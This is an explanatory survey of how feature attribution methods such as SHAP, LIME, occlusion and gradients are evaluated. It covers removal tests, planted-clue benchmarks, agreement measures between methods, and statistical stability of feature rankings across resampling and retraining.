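| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
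| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random order | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search came first on one test and third on two others. Occlusion necessarily came first on the first and third tests. In the last column, oddly, a random order came first and LIME came last.

The insertion rank correlation is at fault here. This test starts with an empty sentence, adds words from least to most relevant and checks whether the output rises steadily. By the usual convention, the least relevant words are those that count against the prediction. Take f = 3p − r − s with all three inputs equal to 1. A correct ordering puts p first and the two opposing features last. Adding features from the bottom up gives outputs of 0, −1, −2 and 1, for a correlation of 0.2. The wrong ordering s, p, r gives 0, −1, 2 and 1, for a correlation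 of 0.6. The output dips before it rises under a good ordering because the opposing words are added first, while a random ordering mixes opposing and supporting words and produces a steadier climb.

To check for the second problem, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, so that words with similar ranks often swapped places. If beam search had relied on words that mattered only in particular fragments, its test scores should have collapsed. They fell slightly faster than those of other methods on two tests, but even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places, beam search kept its lead on the tests where it had been ahead. Zhou and Shah also compared each method's word scores with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search matched the ratings second best, after LIME, although no method matched them closely.

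These results suggest that the search did not just exploit one formula. They do little to strengthen the third step of the argument, because all six tests delete words from a sentence, and the remaining fragments may be unusual inputs for the model. Since the tests are so similar, doing well on all six is closer to passing one test than six. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that the fragments may be unusual but set the issue aside.

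The ordering variant of rate-distortion explanations is open to the same objection, since Macdonald and colleagues judge it by the distortion it minimises. Its win on handwritten digits was not guaranteed, because the search uses an approximation of the distortion and a relaxed version of the problem, while the test runs the network on random noise samples. The win therefore shows that these shortcuts work well enough, but not that low distortion is the right definition of relevance. The classification accuracy they also report doesn't show this either, because it is measured on the same noise-filled images.

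Macdonald and colleagues could fairly reply that they chose the definition first, and that an algorithm should be judged by how well it achieves its aim. Their ordering is the best available for someone who wants the pixels that best preserve the output when noise replaces the rest. The circularity becomes a problem when the same result is used as evidence that the method reveals a network's reasoning better than SHAP or LIME, which have other aims. Zhou and Shah point out that for any attribution method, someone can construct a test that it wins, such as one that measures distance from the method's own scores.

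### Planting the answer

A test that no method can optimise for needs an answer that the method can't see. Zhou and Shah created one by changing the data. They gave the film-review sentences random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted anything, and then planted new clues that did:

- In short additions, they inserted one word at the beginning or end, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other.
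- In long additions, they inserted a whole sentence, such as "A total waste of time." or "This is a great movie!"
- In replacements, they swapped small words and punctuation throughout the text. Every "a", "an" or "the" became "a" for one label and "the" for the other, for instance, and every punctuation mark became a full stop or a comma. This affected 27% of the words on average.

They made each change in two ways, either to texts with both labels or only to texts with one label. A model trained on the altered data can predict the labels only by using the planted words. If there are m of these in a text, precision is the share of them that a method places in its top m:

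| Method | Short, both labels | Short, one label | Long, both labels | Long, one label | Replacement, both labels | Replacement, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
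| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Four methods found the single planted word almost every time. On the other types, the ranking of methods did not match the ranking from the removal tests. SHAP did best on replacements, although it scored below both beam search and LIME on comprehensiveness. The gradient beat SHAP on long additions and beat occlusion on replacements, although it had the worst removal scores of any real method.

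Zhou and Shah attribute this to a mismatch between the tests, which delete words, and what the models learned. Beam search won most clearly when they added a sentence to the texts of only one label. Deleting that sentence turns the text into an ordinary example of the other label, which is the difference the model learned. When both labels have a planted sentence, deleting it leaves a text with neither, which the model never saw in training. The mismatch is greater still for replacements, because the model has learned to tell "a" from "the", and deleting "the" doesn't put "a" in its place.

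Some of the low scores may not be errors by the methods. Planting a clue forces a model to use some of the planted words, but not necessarily all of them. A model could recognise "Surely recommend it!" from the word "recommend" alone, and a model trained on the replacements might use only commas and full stops. An ordering that correctly ranked the unused planted words low would then lose precision.

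How the methods compare also depends on the measure. On long additions to one label, SHAP and the gradient had similar precision (0.75 and 0.77), but SHAP's lowest-ranked planted word was on average 98% of the way down the list, compared with 30% for the gradient.

Planted clues also tend to be simpler than what models learn from natural data. Zhou and Shah note that this kind of evaluation covers only the mechanisms that researchers know how to induce. When they changed only one label, they had to leave out the unaltered texts, because the model recognises those by the absence of a clue, which no ranking of the words present can show.

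### What a win supports

If an ordering wins a removal test, the model's output changed faster when features were replaced in that order than in the other orders tested, for these inputs and this replacement. For some purposes this is enough. An engineer who wants to know which sensor failures would most disrupt a control system can replace readings with the zeros that a broken sensor sends. The unfamiliar inputs this produces are the ones she is worried about, so an ordering optimised for the test suits her purpose.

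Suppose an auditor is checking whether a lender's model relies on postcodes. If replacing an applicant's postcode with another real one changes the model's score, the model depends on the postcode for that applicant, however the attribution methods compare. If the postcode ranks low in the ordering that does best on a removal test, the model may still use it, with another column as a backup. To rule out reliance on postcodes, the auditor would have to change the postcode together with the columns that could stand in for it.

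The claim that one attribution method is generally better than another at showing what models use needs the most support. It becomes credible if the method also does better on models trained to handle missing features, does better when the planted clues resemble what the real model probably learned, and was not optimised for the test in question. Among the methods here, LIME comes closest to meeting these conditions. It did well on the removal tests without optimising for them and found the short planted words every time, but it did worse than SHAP when the clue was a choice between two small words.

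## Measuring agreement between the orderings of two methods

Many people skip removal tests, which compare an ordering with the model's output, and instead check whether two attribution methods give matching orderings for the same prediction. The result depends partly on the measure of agreement, because some measures use only the top of the list while others weight all positions equally.

### The measures

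If one method orders five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another orders them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the orderings differ by two swaps of neighbouring features.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses six measures of agreement, four of which depend only on the top k features. Feature agreement, or top-k overlap, is the fraction of the top k features that the two orderings share. Here both top-3 sets contain features 1, 2 and 3, so the overlap at k = 3 is 1. At k = 1 it is 0, because the orderings start with different features.

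Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both orderings. At k = 3, only feature 3 has the same position in both, so rank agreement is one third. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give its score the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both the same sign and the same position. If the two methods gave feature 3 opposite signs but gave the same sign to every other feature, sign agreement at k = 3 would be two thirds and signed rank agreement would be 0.

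The other two measures cover all the features, or any group that a user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both orderings put in the same order. Five features make ten pairs, and only the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 5) are reversed, so the agreement is 0.8. Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each feature's two positions:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

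Four features move by one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Two more measures are common elsewhere. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Rank-biased overlap averages the top-k overlap O over every k, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} O_k$$

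In the example, the overlaps for k = 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1, and we count them as 1 for larger k. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places.

A score is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated orderings would get. Each feature in one top-k set has a probability of k/n of being in the other, so the expected overlap is k/n. For five features, the averages are:

| Measure | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 against 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | Average for unrelated orderings |
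|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0.20 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Someone could truthfully report anything from no agreement to perfect agreement for this one pair. The 0.88 in the last row is barely above chance, although it looks high.

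Rank agreement can mislead because moving a single feature can reduce it to 0. If two methods order the 44 words of a text identically, except that one method moves the last word to the front, every word changes position and rank agreement is 0 for every k. Yet the top-11 sets share ten words, and Spearman's correlation is 0.87. Spearman's correlation can also mislead, because it gives unimportant features as much weight as important ones. If two methods score four features (10, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03), the correlation is only 0.2, even though both methods give the first feature almost all the relevance.

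### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues chose their measures after interviewing 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States, all of whom regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 88% almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 84% had often run into disagreement. They described several kinds:

- 84% relied most on which features came out on top, usually the first five to ten.
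- 76% looked at whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.
- 72% looked carefully at the order of the top features.
- 64% compared particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score in a loan decision.

Almost nobody compared the scores themselves. Of the 25 people, 24 (96%) thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of an output. This supports Macdonald and colleagues' claim that people mainly want to know which feature scored higher, at least when they use several methods at once.

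### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement between LIME, Kernel SHAP (the version of SHAP that reuses LIME's regression), the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Two of their four datasets were tables. One used seven features to describe each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated a defendant likely to reoffend. The other used 20 features to describe each of 1,000 German loan applicants. The third dataset held news sentences, and the fourth held photographs.

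Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement they found. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they used all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values.

| Data and model | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | all 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
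| News, recurrent network | most pairs | rank agreement below 0.1 at k = 11 |
| News, recurrent network | gradient and gradient × input | top-11 overlap of 0.61 |
| News, recurrent network | LIME and the other methods | rank correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News, recurrent network | Kernel SHAP and the other methods | rank correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs split into regions, ResNet-18 | LIME and Kernel SHAP | rank correlation of 0.90, rank agreement of 0.85 |
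| Photographs as pixels, ResNet-18 | integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation of 0.001 |

Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5. The main text of the 2022 paper doesn't give that figure, and a median wouldn't show that the correlations ranged from almost 0 to 0.90.

Some of the patterns follow from how the measures work. On COMPAS, top-5 overlap and pairwise agreement were slightly higher than the other measures. COMPAS has seven features, so any two top-5 sets must share at least three, and unrelated orderings would average an overlap of 0.71. Agreement was lower on the German data, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more ways to disagree. Some of the drop in rank agreement is expected by chance, because unrelated orderings average 1/7 with seven features and 1/20 with the German data's twenty.

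In the news sentences, k = 11 is a quarter of the average length, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.25, well below the observed 0.61. The low rank agreement is less serious than it looks, because one word that moves a long way can shift all the others by one place.

On the tables, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The formulas explain most of this. Gradient × input is the one-step approximation of integrated gradients with a reference of zero, as Sarpong and Commey note, so both depend on the size of the input, while the gradient doesn't. For f = 2p + q at p = 1 and q = 4, the gradient scores are 2 for p and 1 for q, while the gradient × input scores are 2 for p and 4 for q. The orderings are opposite even though the model is linear and both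 sets of scores are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change and gradient × input measures how much each term adds to the output.

The results on photographs are harder to interpret. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on whether the features are regions or pixels. But they compared only LIME and Kernel SHAP on regions and only gradient-based methods on pixels, so the difference in agreement could come from the methods instead.

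### Choosing between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and asked which they would rely on. The paper reports 24 participants in one place and 25 in another, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68% of their answers, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with different levels of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how often methods conflict.

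When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons had little to do with the model. In 33% of answers, participants cited the method's theory or publication date. In 32%, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23%, they said LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data. Relying on intuition is especially risky when someone is looking for a model's mistakes, because an explanation that accurately shows a strange rule the model uses will look wrong.

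Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, appears to combine the first two groups, or 12 of the 14 people.

These results date from February 2022 and cover small networks, tree-based models and a ResNet-18, but no transformers. *Order in the Court* (2021) had already used Kendall's correlation to show disagreement between LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods. Later work has found that some methods do agree closely on some tasks.

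### Columns of a relational database

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that make predictions from several linked tables. The features were columns, and the scores were global. The study used four databases, including one of clinical trials with 15 tables and 140 columns. Each database had one regression task (predicting a number) and one classification task. The models were two kinds of neural network, one of them a transformer.

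It compared four attribution methods. Single-column ablation, which is occlusion applied to a whole column, replaces every value with the column's average or most common value and measures the average size of the change in the predictions. Two methods estimate Shapley values, one by sampling random orders and the other with Kernel SHAP. The fourth, mask learning, closely resembles the penalised search that Macdonald and colleagues proposed in 2019, but learns one score for each column instead of each pixel.

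Many columns had almost the same score, so Levi-Yosefi and colleagues grouped near-ties before comparing the orderings. They went down the list from the highest score and started a new group whenever a score was more than 1% of the method's score range below the current group's highest score. Columns in a group were each given the group's average rank. For instance, if scores run from 1 to 0, 1.00 and 0.995 form a group, but 0.985 starts a new one because it is 0.015 below 1.00.

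To compare top-k lists, they used a method by Fagin and colleagues. Every column outside the top k gets the same rank, ℓ = (N + k + 1)/2, which is the average of the remaining positions among N columns. With σ₁ and σ₂ as the ranks from two methods, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |\sigma_1(i) - \sigma_2(i)|}{2k\ell - k(k+1)}$$

The denominator is the distance between two top-k lists that share no features. For the orderings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 at k = 3, the distance is 2 and the denominator is 15, so the similarity is 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87. Swapping features 1 and 2 lowers this similarity somewhat but doesn't change plain overlap.

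On the regression tasks, single-column ablation and both Shapley estimates ranked the columns very similarly. Agreement was much lower on the classification tasks, and mask learning often differed from the other three methods. Agreement depended more on the type of task than on the type of network. But there were only four tasks of each type, each with a different target, so it is hard to know whether regression itself caused the higher agreement.

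Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also report that agreement on the regression tasks grew with k. Part of that growth comes from the formula. For 140 columns, unrelated orderings would average a similarity of about 0.19 at k = 28 and 0.67 at k = 140. Even exactly reversed orderings would score 0.5 at k = 140.

The two Shapley estimates often ranked the top columns identically but disagreed further down. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the methods produce their estimates, because both estimates had stopped changing visibly. But both methods estimate the same Shapley values and should agree with enough samples, so some sampling error probably remained. Most columns had scores close to zero, where even a small error can change the order.

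Ties caused another problem for mask learning, which often gave many columns the maximum score of 1. The study broke these ties alphabetically. In a task about Formula 1 drivers, the other three methods ranked the finishing position in earlier races first, while mask learning ranked it fourth despite giving it the maximum score.

Single-column ablation typically ran 9.3 times as fast as Kernel SHAP, which ran 37 times as fast as sampling random orders. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues reasonably suggest using ablation where the rankings agree, but users have to check that agreement first. For example, occlusion and Shapley values rank the features of f = 0.6a + bc in opposite orders.

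Different sets of columns can do equally well on a removal test, so similar scores don't show that two orderings agree. On one clinical-trial task, for example, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of 0.68 at k = 28, but keeping or removing their top columns changed the predictions by nearly the same amount for both methods.

### Combining orderings over many inputs

A global ordering combines results from many inputs, and how they are combined can affect which feature ranks first. Suppose a method gives two features the scores (10, 1) on one input and (1, 2) on each of two others. Their average scores are 4 and 1.67, so the first feature ranks first by average score. Its ranks on the three inputs are 1, 2 and 2, averaging 1.67, while the second feature's are 2, 1 and 1, averaging 1.33, so the second feature ranks first by average rank.

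Averaging scores shows which feature has the largest total effect, even if most of it comes from a few cases, while averaging ranks shows which feature usually matters most. The choice still matters if each input's scores are rescaled to add up to 1, because the average shares are then 0.53 and 0.47 and the first feature ranks first again.

With three or more features, there may be no ordering that agrees with most of the inputs on every pair. If three inputs give the orderings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), then a ranks above b on two inputs, b above c on two, and c above a on two. All three features also have the same average rank.

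*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that combines ranks over many images to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. OSCAR divides each image into regions, averages the attribution scores within each region, and ranks the regions. It then takes each region's median rank over the test images. Achara and colleagues report that ranking within each image first was more informative than combining the scores and then ranking.

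OSCAR applies a single attribution method to three models and produces one rank profile for each, so the differences between profiles come from the models. In one experiment, the model under test predicted whether a person in a photograph had blond hair. Nearly all the women in its training data were blond and nearly all the men were not. Another model predicted gender, and a baseline model predicted hair colour after training on more balanced data.

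If the model under test relies on gender, it should rank regions of the face as the gender model does. However, two face classifiers might rank regions similarly for reasons unrelated to gender. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It fits a straight line to predict the tested model's ranks from the baseline's, does the same for the gender model, and then correlates the two sets of residuals.

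The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the face photographs. In similar experiments, they were 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans, where the shortcut was the patient's sex. When Achara and colleagues made the training data for the photographs and X-rays more balanced, the partial correlations fell, as they should if they reflect the shortcut. The ordinary correlation between the tested model and the gender or sex model changed less.

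The high correlations are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest. Most of the experiments used Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of a network's last layers and enlarges it to image size, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. The significance tests shuffle the regions as if they were independent, which makes a chance match look rarer than it is.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed what the model could use. Achara and colleagues gave less weight to the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and more to those it linked to the task. For one network on the face photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to other places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by about four percentage points for one network and fell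 by about one for another.

### What a disagreement shows

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices, including the reference value and the rule for removing features. Otherwise, it reflects the choices. They suggest checking the following before treating a disagreement as real:

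1. Both methods explain the same output and use the same features. One may explain a probability and the other the raw score behind it, or one may score words and the other parts of words.
2. Both use the same reference value and the same rule for replacing missing features.
3. Neither result changes much with more samples.

By this standard, much of the disagreement in the 2022 study was predictable. Kernel SHAP uses a reference value and the gradient does not, so there was no good reason to expect them to order features the same way. Disagreement between two runs of the same method, however, suggests instability.

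If two methods make all the same choices, they compute the same thing, and only errors can make their results differ. Disagreement is more useful when the methods differ in one known way. For example, occlusion and exact Shapley values give identical scores for any function that is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, if they use the same output, reference value and removal rule. They give different scores for f = 0.6a + bc. Someone who saw only the scores could conclude from this difference that the model contains an interaction between features.

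If one method ranks salary above credit score and another ranks it below, a lender still has to decide whether she wants to know the effect of changing one value or each value's share of the output.

### Training a model for agreement

Another response to disagreement is to train the model so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small neural networks to predict accurately and to receive similar feature scores from two methods, gradients and integrated gradients. Training rewards correlation between the two methods' scores and between their ranks. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. Gradient-based training cannot optimize exact ranks, which change in jumps, so the rank correlation uses a smooth approximation of them.

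With λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients on California housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%, although the training had used neither method. On the electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets in the study, the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

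Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the training works by making the network closer to linear, so the gradient stays almost the same along the path that integrated gradients follow. They treat integrated gradients as the average gradient on that path, but the full formula also multiplies by each feature's distance from its reference value. With that factor, the gradient and integrated gradients can rank features differently even for a linear function such as 2p + q.

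This kind of training can help someone who is still choosing a model and wants explanations that depend less on the choice of method. An auditor can't use it to explain a finished model, because it produces a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't by itself make a model easier to interpret, but suggest it can serve as a sanity check and may justify more trust in the explanations.

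Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an ordering is correct when the methods can fail in the same way. For example, let f = min(x, 1) + 0.1y, with x = 2, y = 1 and a reference value of 0 for both. The output is 1.1, and x accounts for 1.0 of it. The function is flat in x at this point, so the gradient gives x a score of 0 and y a score of 0.1. Gradient × input gives the same scores, as does SmoothGrad if the added noise is small. All three methods rank y first. Integrated gradients give x a score of 1 and y a score of 0.1. A majority vote among the four methods would therefore rank y first, which is the wrong order for explaining what produced the output.

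## Whether an ordering survives resampling and retraining

Two runs of the same attribution method can order the features differently, whether they use the same model or two models trained on the same data. For a single model, drawing more samples brings the estimated scores closer to the exact scores the method defines, which makes the orderings more likely to agree. Two separately trained models may weigh the features differently, so their orderings can conflict even if every score is exact.

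### Sampling error in one model's scores

Suppose two features have true scores of 0.50 and 0.47, and a method estimates each with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042. The true difference of 0.03 is 0.71 times that standard error, so the method ranks the two features in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

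To cut the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order to 5%, the true difference between their scores has to be 1.645 standard errors, up from 0.707. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes (1.645/0.707)², or about 5.4 times as many samples. Halving the true difference would quadruple the number needed. This is why the top of an ordering often settles quickly, while features with nearly equal scores keep changing places.

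The samples can be random feature orders, as in most software for Shapley values, or the records over which a global score is averaged. When both scores come from the same records, their errors are often positively correlated and partly cancel in the difference between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the 24% in this example falls to 16%.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

An error bar on each score is the usual way to report such uncertainty, but it doesn't directly show which positions in the ordering are in doubt. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give each feature a range of positions instead. They treat a global score as an average of many independent values, such as the absolute SHAP value of one feature on each record. A feature's true rank is the one it would get from unlimited records, with the model and the attribution method fixed.

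Their procedure tests every pair of features in both directions, using the differences between the two features' values on the same records. With 30 features, that makes 870 tests, and a few would probably give false results by chance. A correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's, therefore demands much stronger evidence from each one, so that the probability of even a single false result stays below a chosen α. Counting the results then gives the range for each feature:

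- Its best possible position is 1 plus the number of features shown to score higher.
- Its worst possible position is n minus the number of features shown to score lower.

Suppose a lender's model has four features, and the tests show that income and debt each score higher than age and postcode but don't establish an order within either pair. Income and debt each get positions 1 to 2, and age and postcode each get 3 to 4. A range can exclude the true rank only if at least one of the test results behind it is false, so the probability that all the ranges are correct is at least 1 − α.

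The ranges also give a cautious top-k set, which includes every feature whose range covers at least one of the first k positions. For k = 1, the lender's set contains both income and debt. The set may have more than k features, but with the same probability it includes every feature that belongs in the top k. Features with equal true scores share a range of true ranks, so the method can report ties.

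Neuhof and Benjamini show that a feature ordering can change from sample to sample, using a model that predicts bicycle rentals. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 records each, and the month and working-day features changed places between samples. One ordering appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%.

In simulations with a 90% coverage target, the ranges were all correct almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. A simpler method, which resamples the data and records the ranks, fell below the target in some conditions. The coverage guarantee depends on the pairwise tests being accurate, and it can fail when a few records have extremely large scores. Features that the model ignores also get wide ranges. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had a score of zero, and each had a range covering all of the last 31 positions.

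### Verifying the top of an ordering

Someone who needs only the first few features can use a more powerful test. Goldwasser and Hooker apply one to local and global scores. It assumes that the estimates are independent, normal and unbiased, with known variances, but in practice they estimate the variances from the samples.

To verify the order, the procedure tests whether the leading feature really scores higher than every other feature, then whether the second scores higher than those below it, and so on until a feature fails. If the first K features pass, the probability that any of those positions is wrong is at most α. To verify only the top-K set, the user fixes K in advance, and the procedure tests each feature in the set against each feature outside it.

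Neither procedure needs a multiple-testing correction like Holm's, because the leading feature has to pass against every rival, so adding rivals makes a false success harder. The calculation also accounts for the leading feature having been chosen for its highest estimate. When the runner-up is the strongest rival, the test reduces to checking whether the observed gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors at α = 0.1.

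With 5.4 times the original samples, the features scoring 0.50 and 0.47 come out in the right order 95% of the time. But the test verifies that order only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 1.645 standard errors as above it.

A user might be tempted to keep drawing samples and stop as soon as the test succeeds. That gives chance many opportunities to produce a false success, so Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that avoid it:

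- SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that Wald published in 1945, which remains valid whenever the user stops. It demands more evidence in return.
- StableSHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value separately. When it can't separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, using the observed gap to calculate how many it needs. Features that are clearly ahead or clearly out of contention get few samples.

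Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. They treated the most common ranking as the true one. When they checked scores that had already been computed, no input's error rate exceeded α. The error rate also stayed within α for both sampling algorithms wherever they finished within the sampling budget, although StableSHAP's rate equaled α in several cases.

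The results also show that the usual number of samples can support only a small part of an ordering. On the German loan data, the median number of verified positions was one, rising to two at α = 0.2. At α = 0.05, the procedure couldn't verify even the first position for more than a quarter of the applicants. It tended to verify more positions than a version of Neuhof and Benjamini's approach with Holm's correction.

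Verifying a set is also much easier than verifying an order. SPRT-SHAP verified the set of top five features in all ten combinations of dataset and α, but verified their order in only one. A scientist who wants five genes to study next could save a lot of computing by not verifying their order.

The guarantees cover only sampling error. With enough samples, the tests would verify both that Shapley values rank a first in f = 0.6a + bc and that occlusion ranks it last.

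### Equally good models, opposite orders

Neuhof and Benjamini's ranges can also account for retraining if each value in the average comes from a separately trained model. They trained random forests, each about 88% accurate, on different samples of 3,000 records from the COMPAS data. With ten such models, the ranges still showed considerable uncertainty. The true rank in this case is based on the average over many models, so a feature's rank in any single forest may differ from it.

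Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a stronger claim. They are independent researchers, and their preprint of May 2026 argues that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. It concerns global scores and defines the properties as follows:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score.
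- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, leaving no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher in some model and k scores higher in another. A complete ranking has to put one ahead of the other, say j ahead of k. If the ranking is stable, j is also ahead in the model where k scores higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

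The argument is valid, but the premise already contains almost all of the conclusion. A stable and complete ranking is a single fixed list, so it cannot be faithful to every model if some models contradict each other, which is the premise. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple and see their contribution as identifying the right premise and working out its consequences. They also checked the proof by computer, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise but not that real models satisfy it.

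As stated, the premise doesn't require the two models to be accurate. Inaccurate models can produce different orderings of any pair of features, correlated or not, so the claim matters only if accurate models do too. Caraker and colleagues argue separately that this happens when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs of a model then gives another model with the same accuracy, but with the two features' scores exchanged.

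Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, but a linear model shows how close they need to be. Let p and q be two features with the same spread, scaled to a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If the best model gives them coefficients that differ by g, the cheapest way to make them equal adds

$$\frac{g^2(1-\rho)}{2}$$

to the model's expected squared error, and any further shift reverses their order. For coefficients of 0.55 and 0.45, this is 0.005 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.00025 if their correlation is 0.95. Correlation makes a reversal cheap, but so does a small gap. Two strongly correlated features can keep their order if one clearly matters more.

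Caraker and colleagues found this pattern in 50 gradient-boosted tree models they trained on data about breast tumours. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. The mean area and another feature, which have a correlation of 0.82 with each other, changed places in only 2% of comparisons because their importance differed more.

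The point at which the instability starts is harder to identify because it depends heavily on the set-up. In two simulations, a pair of features had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2. The features changed places 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other. The preprint's formula for boosted trees is only a rough guide. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the tree model will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as its partner, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

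### How common the instability is

Measuring disagreement between models requires separating it from sampling error. In the main tumour experiment, each model had its own test records, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning they changed places more than 10% of the time. When all the models used the same test records, only 102 pairs were unstable, so a good part of the original instability came from the choice of records.

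Caraker and colleagues separated the two sources more directly with neural networks. They explained one network 20 times, each time using different records to fill in missing features, and then explained 20 separately trained networks:

| What varied | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| The sample of 50 reference records, one network | 47 |
| The sample of 200 reference records, one network | 18 |
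| The network | 380 |

Quadrupling the sample removed more than half of the sampling instability, but most of the disagreement came from training.

In the preprint, Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and looked at feature pairs with a correlation above 0.5. At least one such pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68% (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%).

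The survey counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair of features changed places, even two near the bottom of the ordering. It didn't measure how often the most important feature changed, though the introduction describes the 68% figure that way. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted as unstable. The unstable share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

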